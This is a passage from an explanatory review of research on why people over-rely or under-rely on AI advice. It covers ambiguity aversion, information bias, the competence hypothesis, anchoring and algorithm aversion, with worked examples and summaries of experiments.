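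The trial has an 80% chance of detecting the predicted pattern if the range raises the weight of advice by about 0.15 among the people who like ambiguity most and lowers it by about 0.15 among those most averse to it. Nguyen's model implies a slightly larger effect, which the trial would detect 85% of the time. If imprecise measurement of people's attitudes to ambiguity weakens the observed pattern, the chance of detection could fall to 62%. Nguyen therefore states in advance that a null result would not show that the prediction was wrong.

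### Experiments that measured attitudes to ambiguity

*Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity*, a laboratory experiment on financial forecasts, provides the strongest evidence against the idea that uncertainty about an AI's accuracy makes people reject its advice. The researchers measured participants' attitudes to ambiguity about the accuracy of a human analyst and a machine-learning one. On the whole, participants were ambiguity-seeking, meaning that they preferred unknown odds, and this preference was about equally strong for both analysts. They also expected the machine to be more accurate, and those who expected greater accuracy from it trusted it more. The paper is probably the published version of "Trusting the Algorithm: A Decision Under Ambiguity", a July 2024 working paper that the business school INSEAD lists under Enrico Diecidue, Ahmed Guecioueur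 and Qiong Xia.

Participants instead showed ambiguity insensitivity, which means they responded too little to differences in likelihood when the probabilities were unknown. The more insensitive they were, the less their trust reflected their beliefs about an analyst's accuracy.

Ambiguity aversion and ambiguity insensitivity have different effects on reliance. Imagine that the user who is right 75% of the time can consult two AIs, and believes that one is right 60% of the time and the other 95%. Aversion lowers the accuracy that the user acts on for both systems. Insensitivity brings the two figures closer together. With invented numbers:

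| User | Treats the 60% AI as | Treats the 95% AI as | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts fully on beliefs | 60% | 95% | Only the better AI |
| Insensitive | 70% | 80% | Only the better AI |
| Insensitive and ambiguity-averse | 62% | 72% | Neither |
| Insensitive and ambiguity-seeking | 78% | 88% | Both |

An insensitive user who is also ambiguity-averse rejects the good system, while an insensitive user who is ambiguity-seeking follows the bad one. Participants in the forecasting experiment resembled the ambiguity-seeking user, who is more likely to rely on AI too much than too little.

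Insensitivity was also stronger among participants with more financial literacy, so it may not reflect a lack of knowledge. The researchers suggest that people who know more about finance see more ambiguity in how accurate a forecast will be.

Schmidt and Biessmann, in *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for a link between ambiguity aversion and agreement with an AI, and did not find one. They first had 248 online workers choose between a sure 25 cents and various lotteries. Half of the lotteries showed their odds in full, and the other half hid part of them. From these choices they estimated how far each person marked down a lottery for ambiguity, using the formula

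probability acted on = midpoint − β × width / 2

where the width is that of the range of possible probabilities. This is the alpha-maxmin rule in another form, with β = 2α − 1, so an α of 0.8 corresponds to a β of 0.6. A positive β means aversion and a negative β means tolerance. Half of the workers were averse and half tolerant.

The workers then judged whether 50 film reviews were positive or negative. One group saw only the reviews. A second also saw the answers of an AI that was right on 80% of the reviews, with the key words highlighted, and a third saw the AI's confidence as well. Seeing the AI's answers made people agree with it more, mainly when it was wrong. Ambiguity aversion made no significant difference to this effect, but the effect was larger among risk-averse workers, who dislike gambling even at known odds.

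This is weak evidence that ambiguity aversion doesn't matter. Only 21 workers were both risk-tolerant and ambiguity-averse, and Schmidt and Biessmann warn that some of their groups were too small to reveal an effect. The workers also didn't give an answer of their own before seeing the AI's advice, so their agreement with the AI doesn't clearly show that they relied on it.

*Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of drivers who find work through apps, tested a different kind of range. The researchers expected drivers to trust and rely on an AI tool less if it gave its estimates as ranges, but they found no significant differences in trust between the versions of the tool. They concluded that different ways of presenting uncertainty do not have a uniform effect. The result has only a limited bearing on ambiguity about accuracy, because a range around an estimate describes what may happen in one case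 and can be wide even if users know exactly how often the tool is right.

### Is ambiguity worse when it comes from a machine?

People who dislike ambiguity in general would reject AI advice in particular only if they saw more ambiguity in it than in the alternative, or disliked its ambiguity more. Research on investors suggests that perceived ambiguity varies more across investments than dislike of ambiguity does. Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and colleagues measured both in *Ambiguity Attitudes About Investments* for a familiar company's shares, a local and a foreign stock index, and a cryptocurrency. Investors who were averse to ambiguity about one asset tended to be averse to it about the others, but how much ambiguity they perceived depended on the asset. Not all investors are averse to ambiguity. Fair Observer reports that about 58% were in one survey.

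In the alpha-maxmin rule, α depends mostly on the person, and the width of the range depends mostly on what they are judging. The same user might therefore accept a navigation app's route but reject a new chatbot's medical advice, without disliking machines in particular.

Experiments that compare machines directly with people do not show such a dislike either. In *On whom would I want to depend; humans or computers?* (Farjam, 2019), participants' outcomes depended either on choices other people had made or on states a computer generated. Those people had not known their choices would affect anyone else, so participants had no reason to fear bad intentions. Participants still preferred to depend on the computer, even when both sources produced the same distribution of outcomes.

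Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo, in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, who may betray that trust. The second player was either a person or a machine that made each choice as often as people did. Participants' attitudes to ambiguity affected how much they trusted the other player, but these attitudes did not differ between people and machines. With these attitudes and participants' expectations taken into account, participants still trusted people less than the machine. Neither experiment involved advice, but if people felt the same way about advisers, a dislike of uncertainty would reduce their reliance on human advisers at least as much as on machines.

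People do sometimes discount a machine's advice. In four experiments with 3,600 Americans, *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) found that investors changed their expectations less in response to an analyst's forecast if the analyst had used AI, which the paper attributes to a belief that such forecasts are less credible. Participants in the INSEAD-listed experiment instead believed the machine was more accurate, and trusted it more. In both cases, people's beliefs about the quality of the forecasts, rather than a dislike of unknown odds, can explain why they responded differently to humans and machines. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of recent experiments, similarly concludes that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion.

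### Avoiding unknown odds that can only be better

Under the alpha-maxmin rule, people avoid unknown odds because those odds might be bad. Jabarian and Lazarus tested whether people also avoid unknown odds that cannot be worse than the known odds. One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and another holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A participant draws a ball from an urn, puts it back, draws again from the same urn and wins $3 if the two balls have the same colour.

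If a share *r* of the balls is red, the chance of a match is

*r*² + (1 − *r*)² = ½ + 2(*r* − ½)².

The chance of winning is exactly one half with the known urn. With the unknown urn it is at least one half whatever the urn contains, and higher if the colours are uneven. For example, it is 5/9 with one third red and two thirds blue. Jabarian and Lazarus asked people how much money they would accept in place of each gamble, and 55% of the 708 people in their final sample valued the known urn more highly.

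Confusion does not seem to explain the preference for the known urn. Some participants first compared pairs of unknown urns and correctly preferred those with more uneven colours, which shows that they understood how the gamble worked. They still favoured the known urn as strongly as everyone else. The alpha-maxmin rule cannot explain the preference either, whatever the value of α, unless people thought the two draws were connected. Jabarian and Lazarus conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake.

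Some users might do the same with AI advice. If the developer's range were 80 to 95 correct cases out of 100, even the lowest value would beat the user's own 75%, so under the alpha-maxmin rule even the most pessimistic user would follow the AI. Someone who avoids unknown odds simply because they are unknown might still refuse, which would be a clear case of underreliance caused by ambiguity.

### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

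Economists have argued since 1961 about whether people who bet on white in Ellsberg's problem are making an error. That year, Howard Raiffa pointed out that they can do better by flipping a coin and betting on green if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever colour comes out of the unknown urn, the coin has a 50% chance of having picked it. That chance is known, and it is higher than the 49% chance of white.

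Kuzmics and colleagues list four reasons why an ambiguity-averse person might still bet on white. The person may not think of using a coin, may not work through the argument, or may not have a coin. The most serious reason is that they may be unable to commit to the result of the flip. Once the coin has landed heads, they face a bet on green with unknown odds, which they have the same reason to avoid as before. They will want to flip again, and may end up betting on white. Bocconi University reports on work by Andrei Savochkin and colleagues on the wider problem of keeping decisions consistent as new information arrives. Under one of the leading models of ambiguity, this is possible only in certain conditions.

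Kuzmics and colleagues call a choice reasonable, for the person making it, if they would still make it after thinking it through. They tested this by showing people short videos before a single bet. One video explained that the coin wins half the time whichever ball comes out. The other pointed out that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is unknown again. For some participants the coin was a fourth option, and the experimenters committed themselves to carrying out the bet. Others could only imagine a coin. The table gives the share who bet on white:

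| Videos shown | No coin option | Coin option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| Case for the coin | 27% | 29% |
| Unknown odds after the flip | not tested | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

People who had seen both videos bet on white less often than those who had seen neither when the coin was on offer, and more often when it was not. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as evidence that many people endorse ambiguity aversion on reflection, as long as they can't avoid the unknown odds. But each group had only 44 to 60 people, and the rise from 45% to 58% without the coin could be chance. The gap between 58% and 23% is much too large to be chance, although the researchers decided to test it only after seeing the data. The results also depend on which arguments people hear. When the coin was not on offer, people who had seen only the case for it bet on white 27% of the time.

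The 23% who still bet on white when a guaranteed coin bet was available are harder to defend. The coin bet offered a better chance of winning, at known odds, and no standard model of ambiguity aversion is consistent with turning it down.

Risk experts were as wary of unknown odds as other people in an experiment that Ilke Aydogan, Loïc Berger and a Bocconi colleague ran at an actuarial conference in Berlin, according to Bocconi University. This makes it unlikely that people make Ellsberg's choices mainly because they find complicated probabilities hard to handle, since professionals who price complicated risks should then be less averse to ambiguity. The result doesn't show that the aversion is sensible, even though experts share it.

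Raiffa's argument does not apply to the user who is right 75% of the time and rejects an AI whose accuracy is somewhere between 65% and 95%. On a two-option question, the user could flip a coin to decide whether to follow the AI or pick the opposite answer. This would remove the ambiguity, but the user would be right only half the time.

The range also doesn't show that the AI is the better choice. Its midpoint equals the AI's expected accuracy only if high and low values are equally likely, and the developer has not said that they are. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, this refusal is therefore not a demonstrated bias, though it would be if the range were 80 to 95.

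The number of decisions also matters. For one decision, a user who thinks that high and low values are equally likely should treat the range as equivalent to a known accuracy of 80%. But a hospital might use the AI on 1,000 patients. If the accuracy is known to be 80% and mistakes are independent from patient to patient, the hospital can expect about 200 errors, give or take 25. If it knows only the range, it could face anywhere from about 50 to about 350 errors, because the same unknown accuracy applies to all the patients. A hospital that could not tolerate 350 errors would have a good reason to prefer staff with a known accuracy of 75%, even if it had no aversion to ambiguity. Nguyen's trial largely removes this reason by paying each participant for only one randomly chosen decision.

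Repeated use also gives the hospital a reason to try the AI on some patients first. If the hospital can check the results, it will soon learn whether the AI's accuracy is closer to 65% or 95%, and can then drop the AI or use it for everyone.

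## When does the same bias push people the other way?

Ambiguity aversion seems likely to make people reject AI advice and information bias to make them rely on it, but either can have the opposite effect. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may follow the AI because they find their own judgement more uncertain. Someone who always wants more information may keep looking after receiving sound advice, and so fail to act on it.

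### Whose accuracy is less certain

Let *m* be the midpoint of the range of accuracy that a user thinks possible, and *w* the width of that range. The worst case is then *m* − *w*/2 and the best case is *m* + *w*/2, so the alpha-maxmin rule, which weights them by α and 1 − α, gives

value = α(*m* − *w*/2) + (1 − α)(*m* + *w*/2) = *m* − (α − 0.5)*w*.

An ambiguity-averse user, whose α is above 0.5, values an option at less than its midpoint, and the gap grows with the width of the range. This applies to the user's own judgement as well as to the AI. The user therefore follows the AI when

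*m*(AI) − *m*(self) > (α − 0.5) × (*w*(AI) − *w*(self)).

The left side is the AI's lead in accuracy, judged by the midpoints. The right side is the lead the user demands before following it. An ambiguity-averse user demands a positive lead if the AI's range is wider than their own. If their own range is wider, the required lead is negative, so they may follow an AI that looks less accurate than they are. Ambiguity aversion makes no difference if the ranges are equally wide.

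Take a user with an α of 0.8 who knows that an AI is right 70% of the time but puts their own accuracy anywhere between 55% and 95%. They value their own judgement at 75 − 0.3 × 40 = 63%, so they follow the AI, although the midpoint of their own range is 75%. The table compares this case with three others in which α is also 0.8:

| AI's accuracy | User's own accuracy | Value of AI | Value of own judgement | Choice |
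|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65–95% | 75% | 71% | 75% | Keeps own answer |
| 65–95% | 60–90% | 71% | 66% | Follows the AI |
| 70% | 75% | 70% | 75% | Keeps own answer |
| 70% | 55–95% | 70% | 63% | Follows the AI |

In the first and last rows, ambiguity aversion makes the user choose the option with the lower midpoint. If the midpoints in the last row are correct and the mistakes are independent, the user would get 150 of 200 two-option questions right by working alone and 140 by always following the AI. Always following it would add 45 overreliance errors and avoid 35 underreliance errors.

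The directions reverse for users who like ambiguity (α below 0.5). They favour whichever option has the wider range, so they may follow a new AI because nobody knows how good it is.

The condition is a deduction from the rule, not an experimental finding. Nguyen's trial varies what people read about the AI's accuracy but not what they know about their own accuracy, so it tests only one side of the condition.

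Experiments with urns suggest that the rule is only roughly right about width. Camerer and Weber (1992), in *Recent Developments in Modeling Preferences*, review one by Becker and Brownson in which ambiguity-averse people gave up 28% of a bet's expected value to swap an urn with 40 to 60 red balls for one with exactly 50. Even someone who considered only the worst case, 40 balls, should have given up no more than 20%. In another experiment, Curley and Yates found that ambiguity aversion was stronger when one of the two urns had known odds than when both were ambiguous. Exact odds seem to have extra appeal. If the same is true of advice, a user with only a vague idea of their own accuracy may be drawn to an AI with a precise accuracy figure even more than the condition implies.

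Ambiguity aversion also tends to fade when success is unlikely. In the Curley and Yates experiment, about 80% of people disliked the ambiguous urn when the average chance of winning was 80%, but people were indifferent when that chance was below 40%. In other experiments, people mildly preferred ambiguity when the chance of winning was low. So on a very hard question, where even a good AI is usually wrong, uncertainty about its accuracy might put people off less, or even attract them.

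Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, suggest that such reversals may reflect people's beliefs about the probability rather than a taste for ambiguity. When people imagined having estimated the probability of a loss at 1% and being very unsure of the figure, 75% expected their next estimate to be higher. When the figure was 90%, 58% expected the next estimate to be lower. Users told that an AI is "about 90% accurate, but we are not sure" may likewise assume that it is less than 90% accurate.

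### When people prefer their own judgement

The alpha-maxmin rule treats a person's own judgement like any other uncertain option, but Heath and Tversky proposed that people do not. Under their competence hypothesis, when two bets seem equally likely to win, people prefer the one on a subject they feel they know about.

In their first experiment, 55 students answered multiple-choice questions with four options and stated how confident they were in each answer. They could then bet on their answer or on a lottery with the same chance of winning. Someone who was 75% confident, for example, could choose a lottery that won 75% of the time. The lottery's odds were exact and the student's were a guess, so an ambiguity-averse student should always have preferred the lottery. The table shows how often students bet on their own answer:

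| Confidence in own answer | Paid students | Unpaid students |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50% and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75–100% | 55% | 69% |

In a repeat of the experiment, students still bet on their own answers to high-confidence questions 70% of the time when the lottery's chance of winning was six percentage points higher.

Feeling knowledgeable about a subject affects people's choices separately from their confidence in a particular answer. When 108 students predicted events such as the winner of the next best-picture Oscar, many gave their own predictions less than a 50% chance. On subjects they said they knew well, they still preferred betting on these predictions to a lottery with the same odds 61% of the time, compared with 36% on other subjects.

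This preference can lead people to choose worse bets. In another experiment, 23 students who considered themselves knowledgeable about either football or politics, but not both, ranked three bets that they thought were equally likely to win. On average, they ranked a prediction in their strong subject first, a lottery second and a prediction in their weak subject third. But the lotteries would have won 69% of the time, the predictions in the weak subject 64% and those in the strong subject only 60%, because the students were most overconfident about the subject they felt they knew.

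Overconfidence does not explain the whole preference, however. Heath and Tversky asked 68 students to price bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some priced a bet that New York and San Francisco are more than 2,500 miles apart by air, and others priced a bet that they are less than 2,500 miles apart. Students also priced opposite bets about the distance between Beijing and Bangkok. The chances of two opposite claims must add up to 100%, so overconfidence about one should lower the price of the other. But across 12 such pairs, students offered an average of $7.12 for bets on familiar subjects and $5.96 for bets on unfamiliar ones, and they priced a coin toss for the same prize at $7.

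Heath and Tversky attribute the preference to credit and blame. People who feel knowledgeable can take credit for a correct prediction and call a wrong one an upset. People who feel ignorant get little credit for a lucky guess and may look foolish if they are wrong.

The alpha-maxmin rule cannot explain this if each person has a single α above 0.5. Even if knowing a subject narrowed the range around a person's own accuracy to a single value, they would only be indifferent between their answer and a lottery with that chance of winning. They would prefer their own answer only if their α for their own judgement were below 0.5, whatever their α for other things. With an α of 0.4 for their own judgement, the user who put their accuracy between 55% and 95% would value it at 79% and reject an AI that they knew to be right 78% of the time.

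Some ambiguity aversion remains even when people feel competent. In three experiments, Klein, Moore and colleagues (2010) separated the effects of feeling competent and of ambiguity aversion, and found strong evidence for both. In the first experiment, people preferred known odds to a bet on their own ability when the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubt about that ability.

### Confident and unsure users

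An AI that users know to be right 70% of the time resembles the lottery in these experiments. The competence hypothesis predicts that users who feel knowledgeable will underrely on the AI, keeping their own answers even when it is slightly more accurate, while users who feel ignorant will overrely on it, following its advice even when they are slightly more accurate themselves. Users who feel knowledgeable may also misjudge how much they know, as the students who bet on their strong subject misjudged their chances.

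The prediction for unsure users is weaker when the AI's accuracy is unknown, because they then don't know the exact odds of either option. Their choice may depend largely on how they explain the AI's mistakes. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that people dislike betting on questions they know little about mainly when they think the answer is knowable, and that an element of pure chance can make such a bet more attractive. An unsure user may therefore be more comfortable following the AI if they see its mistakes as bad luck than if they think a better-informed person would have spotted them.

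### What users compare the AI with

How ignorant people feel also depends on what they are comparing. In a 1995 experiment by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky, which Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005) describe in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, 141 Stanford students priced tickets that could win $100, depending on the colour of a chip drawn from a bag. One bag held 50 red and 50 black chips, and the other held 100 in unknown proportions. Some students priced a ticket for only one bag, while others priced both:

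| | Known bag | Unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| Different students priced each bag | $17.94 | $18.42 |
| Same students priced both bags | $24.34 | $14.85 |

Students showed ambiguity aversion only when they could compare the bags. Fox and Tversky's explanation, the comparative ignorance hypothesis, is that people pay little attention to how vague the odds are until a contrast with something more familiar makes them feel uninformed.

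Later experiments disagree about how much ambiguity aversion depends on comparison. Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, also found a larger price gap when people compared the bets, but a gap remained when they didn't. *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* reports support for the hypothesis in an experimental market, whereas Dolan and Jones, in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity*, found none among 93 participants. Arlo-Costa and Helzner gave 97 students a similar task with a $55 prize. Students who had seen only one bag so far offered about $14 to $15 for the known bag and $5 to $6 for the unknown one. Comparison probably strengthens ambiguity aversion but does not seem necessary for it.

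When experiments ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, this encourages them to compare the two. The comparison should make the AI less attractive to users who feel they know the subject well and know little about the AI, but more attractive to users who realize from it how little they know.

Research on human advice offers some support for the second possibility. *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion* (PsyPost) describes a study in which people tried to explain something they thought they understood. They revised their beliefs far more in response to experts' opinions than to the public's, but only after finding that they couldn't explain it. Failing to explain how a helicopter takes off also affected their views on economic issues. This fits the idea that people rely more on advice when they feel less certain of their own judgement,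 but they may simply have lowered their estimate of their own accuracy.

Without such a prompt, people may be overconfident. *Known Unknowns* (2015) proposes that overconfidence often comes from neglecting missing evidence. In the rule's terms, a user who overlooks what they don't know underestimates how uncertain their own accuracy is. If they also dislike ambiguity, they are more likely to reject an AI whose accuracy they know to be uncertain.

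### Asking for more after good advice

Information bias can cause overreliance when the unnecessary information is the AI's advice, because the user already has a good answer but asks anyway. It can cause underreliance when the AI's advice is already good enough to act on but the user keeps asking for explanations or second opinions.

Suppose a user is 60% sure of A on a two-option question, and an AI that is right 90% of the time recommends B. The chance that B is correct is

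(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 86%,

so the user should switch. Instead, they consult a second AI, which is right 75% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the first. If the second AI says B, the chance that B is correct rises to 95%. If it says A, the chance falls to 67%, but B is still the better choice. The second opinion therefore has no value for this decision.

A second AI's advice does harm if the user treats its disagreement with the first AI as a reason to go back to A. In 100 such cases, the second AI will recommend A about 32 times. B is correct in 21 of these and A in 11, so going back to A adds 21 underreliance errors and avoids 11 overreliance errors. The user's accuracy falls from 86% to 75%.

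Asking for more information is sometimes worthwhile. If a third AI, as accurate as the second and also independent, gave the answer A as well, A would become the better choice, with a 60% chance of being correct. So two more opinions can be worth having even when one is not. An explanation can also be valuable if it might reveal that the AI has misread the question.

In Bastardi and Shafir's experiments, people seemed to treat a fact as more important once they had waited for it, which suggests why users might give a useless second opinion too much weight. Delay can also cause underreliance without changing anyone's mind. If a doctor is still asking questions when the time to decide runs out, the original treatment plan stands, even if the AI has correctly recommended another.

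Camerer and Weber describe an experiment by Ross in which participants decided whether to launch a product after seeing five experts' estimates of the chances that other firms would compete. When the experts disagreed more, participants took longer and spent more time on the estimates for the worst outcome, but they made roughly the same choices. The experts were human, and participants were looking at estimates they already had rather than requesting new ones.

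### Two biases or one?

Camerer and Weber's account of ambiguity suggests that information bias and ambiguity aversion are two responses to the same discomfort, rather than opposing forces, one always leading to overreliance and the other to underreliance. They define ambiguity as uncertainty about probability that arises because relevant, knowable information is missing. People who dislike missing information should value anything that fills the gap, even if it will not change their decision. Their example is a survey in which patients wanted to know more than doctors usually told them but did not want a greater role in medical decisions.

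*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* predicts how people will judge rules that a machine-learning system has found in data. Ambiguity aversion should make them prefer rules without unfamiliar conditions, and information bias should make them prefer rules with redundant conditions. Neither prediction comes from an experiment with such rules.

Golman, Loewenstein and Gurney (2018) formalize a similar idea in *Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity*. In their model, betting on something uncertain draws people's attention to what they don't know. They avoid the bet if this gap is unpleasant to think about, and may seek the bet out if the gap is pleasant to think about. The model can therefore explain both ambiguity aversion and ambiguity seeking, but researchers have to measure separately how pleasant the gap is, or the model would fit almost any choice.

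*When Curiosity Kills the Profits* (Jamison and Karlan, 2008) provides some evidence of a link between ambiguity aversion and wanting more information. The study measured ambiguity aversion with urn questions among 124 participants in Berkeley, most of whom then took part in two-person auctions. Bidders could say whether they preferred that both people see what the item was worth to each of them, or that each see only their own value. Sharing the values encouraged higher bids and reduced average profits from 8.04 to 5.91. At least half of the participants still preferred to share them, and more ambiguity-averse participants were more likely to prefer this.

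The correlation was weak (0.234), accounting for about 5% of the variation. The information could also change a person's bid, so it was not strictly useless, and it reduced profits because the opponent had it too. People who rounded their bids to multiples of 5 or 10 tended to prefer shared values, so some may have wanted the information because it saved them from thinking.

Other experiments count against the narrowest version of a shared cause, that people want useless information because they do not know the odds. The people who wanted the useless scan in Baron and colleagues' problem knew all the probabilities, and so did those who paid for useless information about Eliaz and Schotter's boxes. A broader dislike of missing information could explain both results, because participants did not know which disease the patient had or which of the two chances applied. But people hardly ever paid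 for the information after they had chosen a box. If there is a shared cause, it seems to be a dislike of deciding while information is missing, rather than of missing information in general.

An experiment on AI advice could test these explanations. Suppose users know that they are right 75% of the time and that an AI is right between 80% and 95% of the time. They should follow the AI anywhere in that range, so knowing its exact accuracy would not help them decide. Researchers could offer to sell them the exact figure, or a fact that is just as useless but does not narrow the range, such as which of two equally accurate versions of the AI produced the answer. If a dislike of unknown odds causes information bias, people who are ambiguity-averse in urn experiments should pay more than others for the exact figure but not for the other fact. If the cause is a broader dislike of missing information,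 they should pay more for both. If the biases are separate, ambiguity aversion should not predict what people pay for either.

Researchers could also give only some users the chance to ask for the exact figure. If asking and rejecting are two responses to the same discomfort, users who can ask should reject the AI less often. If the biases have separate causes, the offer should lead to more questions but not necessarily fewer rejections. The test case should be users who learn that the AI's accuracy is 80%, the bottom of the range. If the biases share a cause, these users should follow the AI more often than users who know only the range, even though 80% is the lowest figure they could have been given.

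## How can these biases be told apart from other causes of the same behaviour?

Suppose a doctor changes a correct diagnosis after an AI suggests a wrong one. Information bias could explain this if the doctor asked for advice they did not need and then felt it should count. But the doctor may instead have stopped checking because a computer was doing the work, or may have thought the AI more accurate than it is. The recorded answer is the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Telling doctors how accurate the AI is should help those who overestimate it, but probably not those who have stopped checking. Underreliance raises the same problem. Raees and Papangelis note that people may reject advice because they think the system is inferior or because they feel able to decide without it.

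Researchers sometimes name a cause when they have observed only an error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers labelled it "automation bias" when participants followed the AI's wrong advice and "algorithm aversion" when they rejected its correct advice. But neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, so much of this behaviour may have had little to do with automation. A difference between switching for the AI and for the human did appear in the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the 702 came.

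### Different causes, identical answers

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula that describes several biases. It uses odds, so a user who is 75% sure of an answer has odds of 3 to 1 on it. A rational user multiplies the odds from three sources: what they believed beforehand, the evidence in the case, and the AI's answer. A biased user raises one of these to a power other than 1, which gives it too much or too little weight. The power is above 1 for the AI's answer in anchoring and for the earlier belief in confirmation bias.

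The table applies a simpler version to two users who favour A when an AI recommends B. Each user divides their own odds, which already combine their earlier belief with the evidence, by the AI's odds.

| User | Odds on A | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| **90% sure of A, AI right 75% of the time** | | |
| Weighs the advice correctly | 9 / 3 = 3 | Keeps A |
| Anchors on the advice (power of 3) | 9 / 3³ = 0.33 | Switches to B |
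| Believes the AI is right 96% of the time | 9 / 27 = 0.33 | Switches to B |
| **75% sure of A, AI right 80% of the time** | | |
| Weighs the advice correctly | 3 / 4 = 0.75 | Switches to B |
| Gives the advice too little weight (power of 0.5) | 3 / √4 = 1.5 | Keeps A |
| Is ambiguity-averse and treats the AI as right 67% of the time | 3 / 2 = 1.5 | Keeps A |

Anchoring and a mistaken belief can each lead a user to switch to the AI's answer, and ambiguity aversion and simple underweighting can each lead a user to refuse its advice. To identify the cause, researchers need an observation for which the competing explanations make different predictions.

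### Other reasons to follow the AI

Kahn and colleagues use "automation bias" to mean letting a machine's recommendation replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". People may then follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Before following wrong advice, a doctor with automation bias would be expected to open fewer of the patient's records than a doctor working alone, and a doctor with information bias would be expected to open more.

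*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. Participants with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost never declined. When they were not paid for accuracy, they were right about a third as often as people without the AI. When they were paid for it, they asked for advice less and overrode it more often. Payment did not change how good the AI was, so a lack of effort probably explains part of the overreliance. A general desire for information does not explain why people asked for less advice when they were paid for accuracy.

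Anchoring means starting from a given answer and adjusting too little. Rastogi and colleagues told 47 participants that an AI was 85% accurate and asked them to predict whether students would pass a course. On 8 of the 36 questions, the researchers reversed the AI's correct answer. Participants rejected these wrong answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per question and 67% when they had 25.

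Participants had read the same accuracy figure in both cases, so their belief in it cannot explain the difference. But extra time may just have helped them read the students' details. Every question came with the AI's answer, so the experiment cannot show whether people working without it would have improved as much.

Agreement with an AI is also an uncertain sign of anchoring, because the AI's answer may be a sensible starting point. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, gives the example of valuing a four-bedroom house by starting from the price of the three-bedroom one next door. Researchers can get clearer evidence by telling people that the advice is worthless, because anyone who still moves towards it has no good reason to. Comparing people who asked for advice with people who received it unasked would separate anchoring from information bias, since anchoring should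 affect both groups equally.

### Other reasons to reject the AI

Algorithm aversion, in its original sense, is a reaction to mistakes. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) traces the idea to a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people avoided algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms were more accurate than human forecasters. Seeing mistakes can have the opposite effect on people who are averse to ambiguity. Suppose users think an AI is right about 80% of the time, and then see a record of 100 answers with 20 mistakes. Ambiguity-averse users should rely on the AI more, because the record narrows the range of possible accuracy, while algorithm-averse users should rely on it less, because they have now seen it fail.

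Herold and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI's mistakes more harshly than a person's. They analysed answers from 810 of the 900 people they recruited. Each participant saw 24 records, each listing eight outcomes as successes or failures, and said whether they would count on the ninth being a success. Everyone saw the same records, but some were told that these showed an AI's stock predictions, others a person's, and others dice rolls. Participants earned £0.75 if one randomly chosen decision was correct.

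Participants were more likely to bet on success after mostly successes than after mostly failures. The gap was 61 percentage points when they bet on people, 56 when they bet on the AI and 30 when they bet on dice. The difference between people and the AI was significant in a regression that used all the individual decisions, but not in a simple comparison. In the regression, participants were slightly more willing to bet on the AI than on a person after mostly failures, which is the reverse of algorithm aversion. Ambiguity aversion should not have affected the answers much, because the odds were unknown whether participants bet on success or failure.

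Participants then learned how many of their own answers had been right, and chose an AI or a person as the source of one more record. The researchers had arranged the correct answers so that most people in one half of the sample did well and most in the other half did badly. The table shows how many chose the source they had already seen:

| Source seen before | Group that mostly did well | Group that mostly did badly |
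|---|---|---|
| AI | 65% | 47% |
| Person | 25% | 12% |

Doing badly did not put participants off the AI significantly more than it put them off human forecasters. This is only indirect evidence about algorithm aversion, because the feedback was about their own answers. Participants also made no stock forecasts themselves, so the experiment does not show whether they would have replaced their own forecasts with the AI's.

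*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on personal finance with no visible mistakes. The AI always gave sound advice, and participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable still accepted less of its advice over time. The researchers attribute this to the mental effort of comparing each recommendation with their own view, though some participants may have thought sound advice was wrong.

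People also tend to overweight their own opinion, whoever the adviser is. They typically move only about a third of the way towards advice when averaging the two opinions would be more accurate, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Researchers can separate this habit from ambiguity aversion by telling users their own exact accuracy and the AI's. This removes the ambiguity, but users who overweight their own opinion should still move too little towards the advice.

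### Causes that can work in either direction

In the formula above, confirmation bias only exaggerates an earlier belief. The term usually also covers favouring evidence that supports that belief. For example, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely.

Confirmation bias can look like algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues use algorithm aversion to explain why the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. But a crew already convinced that it was under attack might have rejected the same information from a person.

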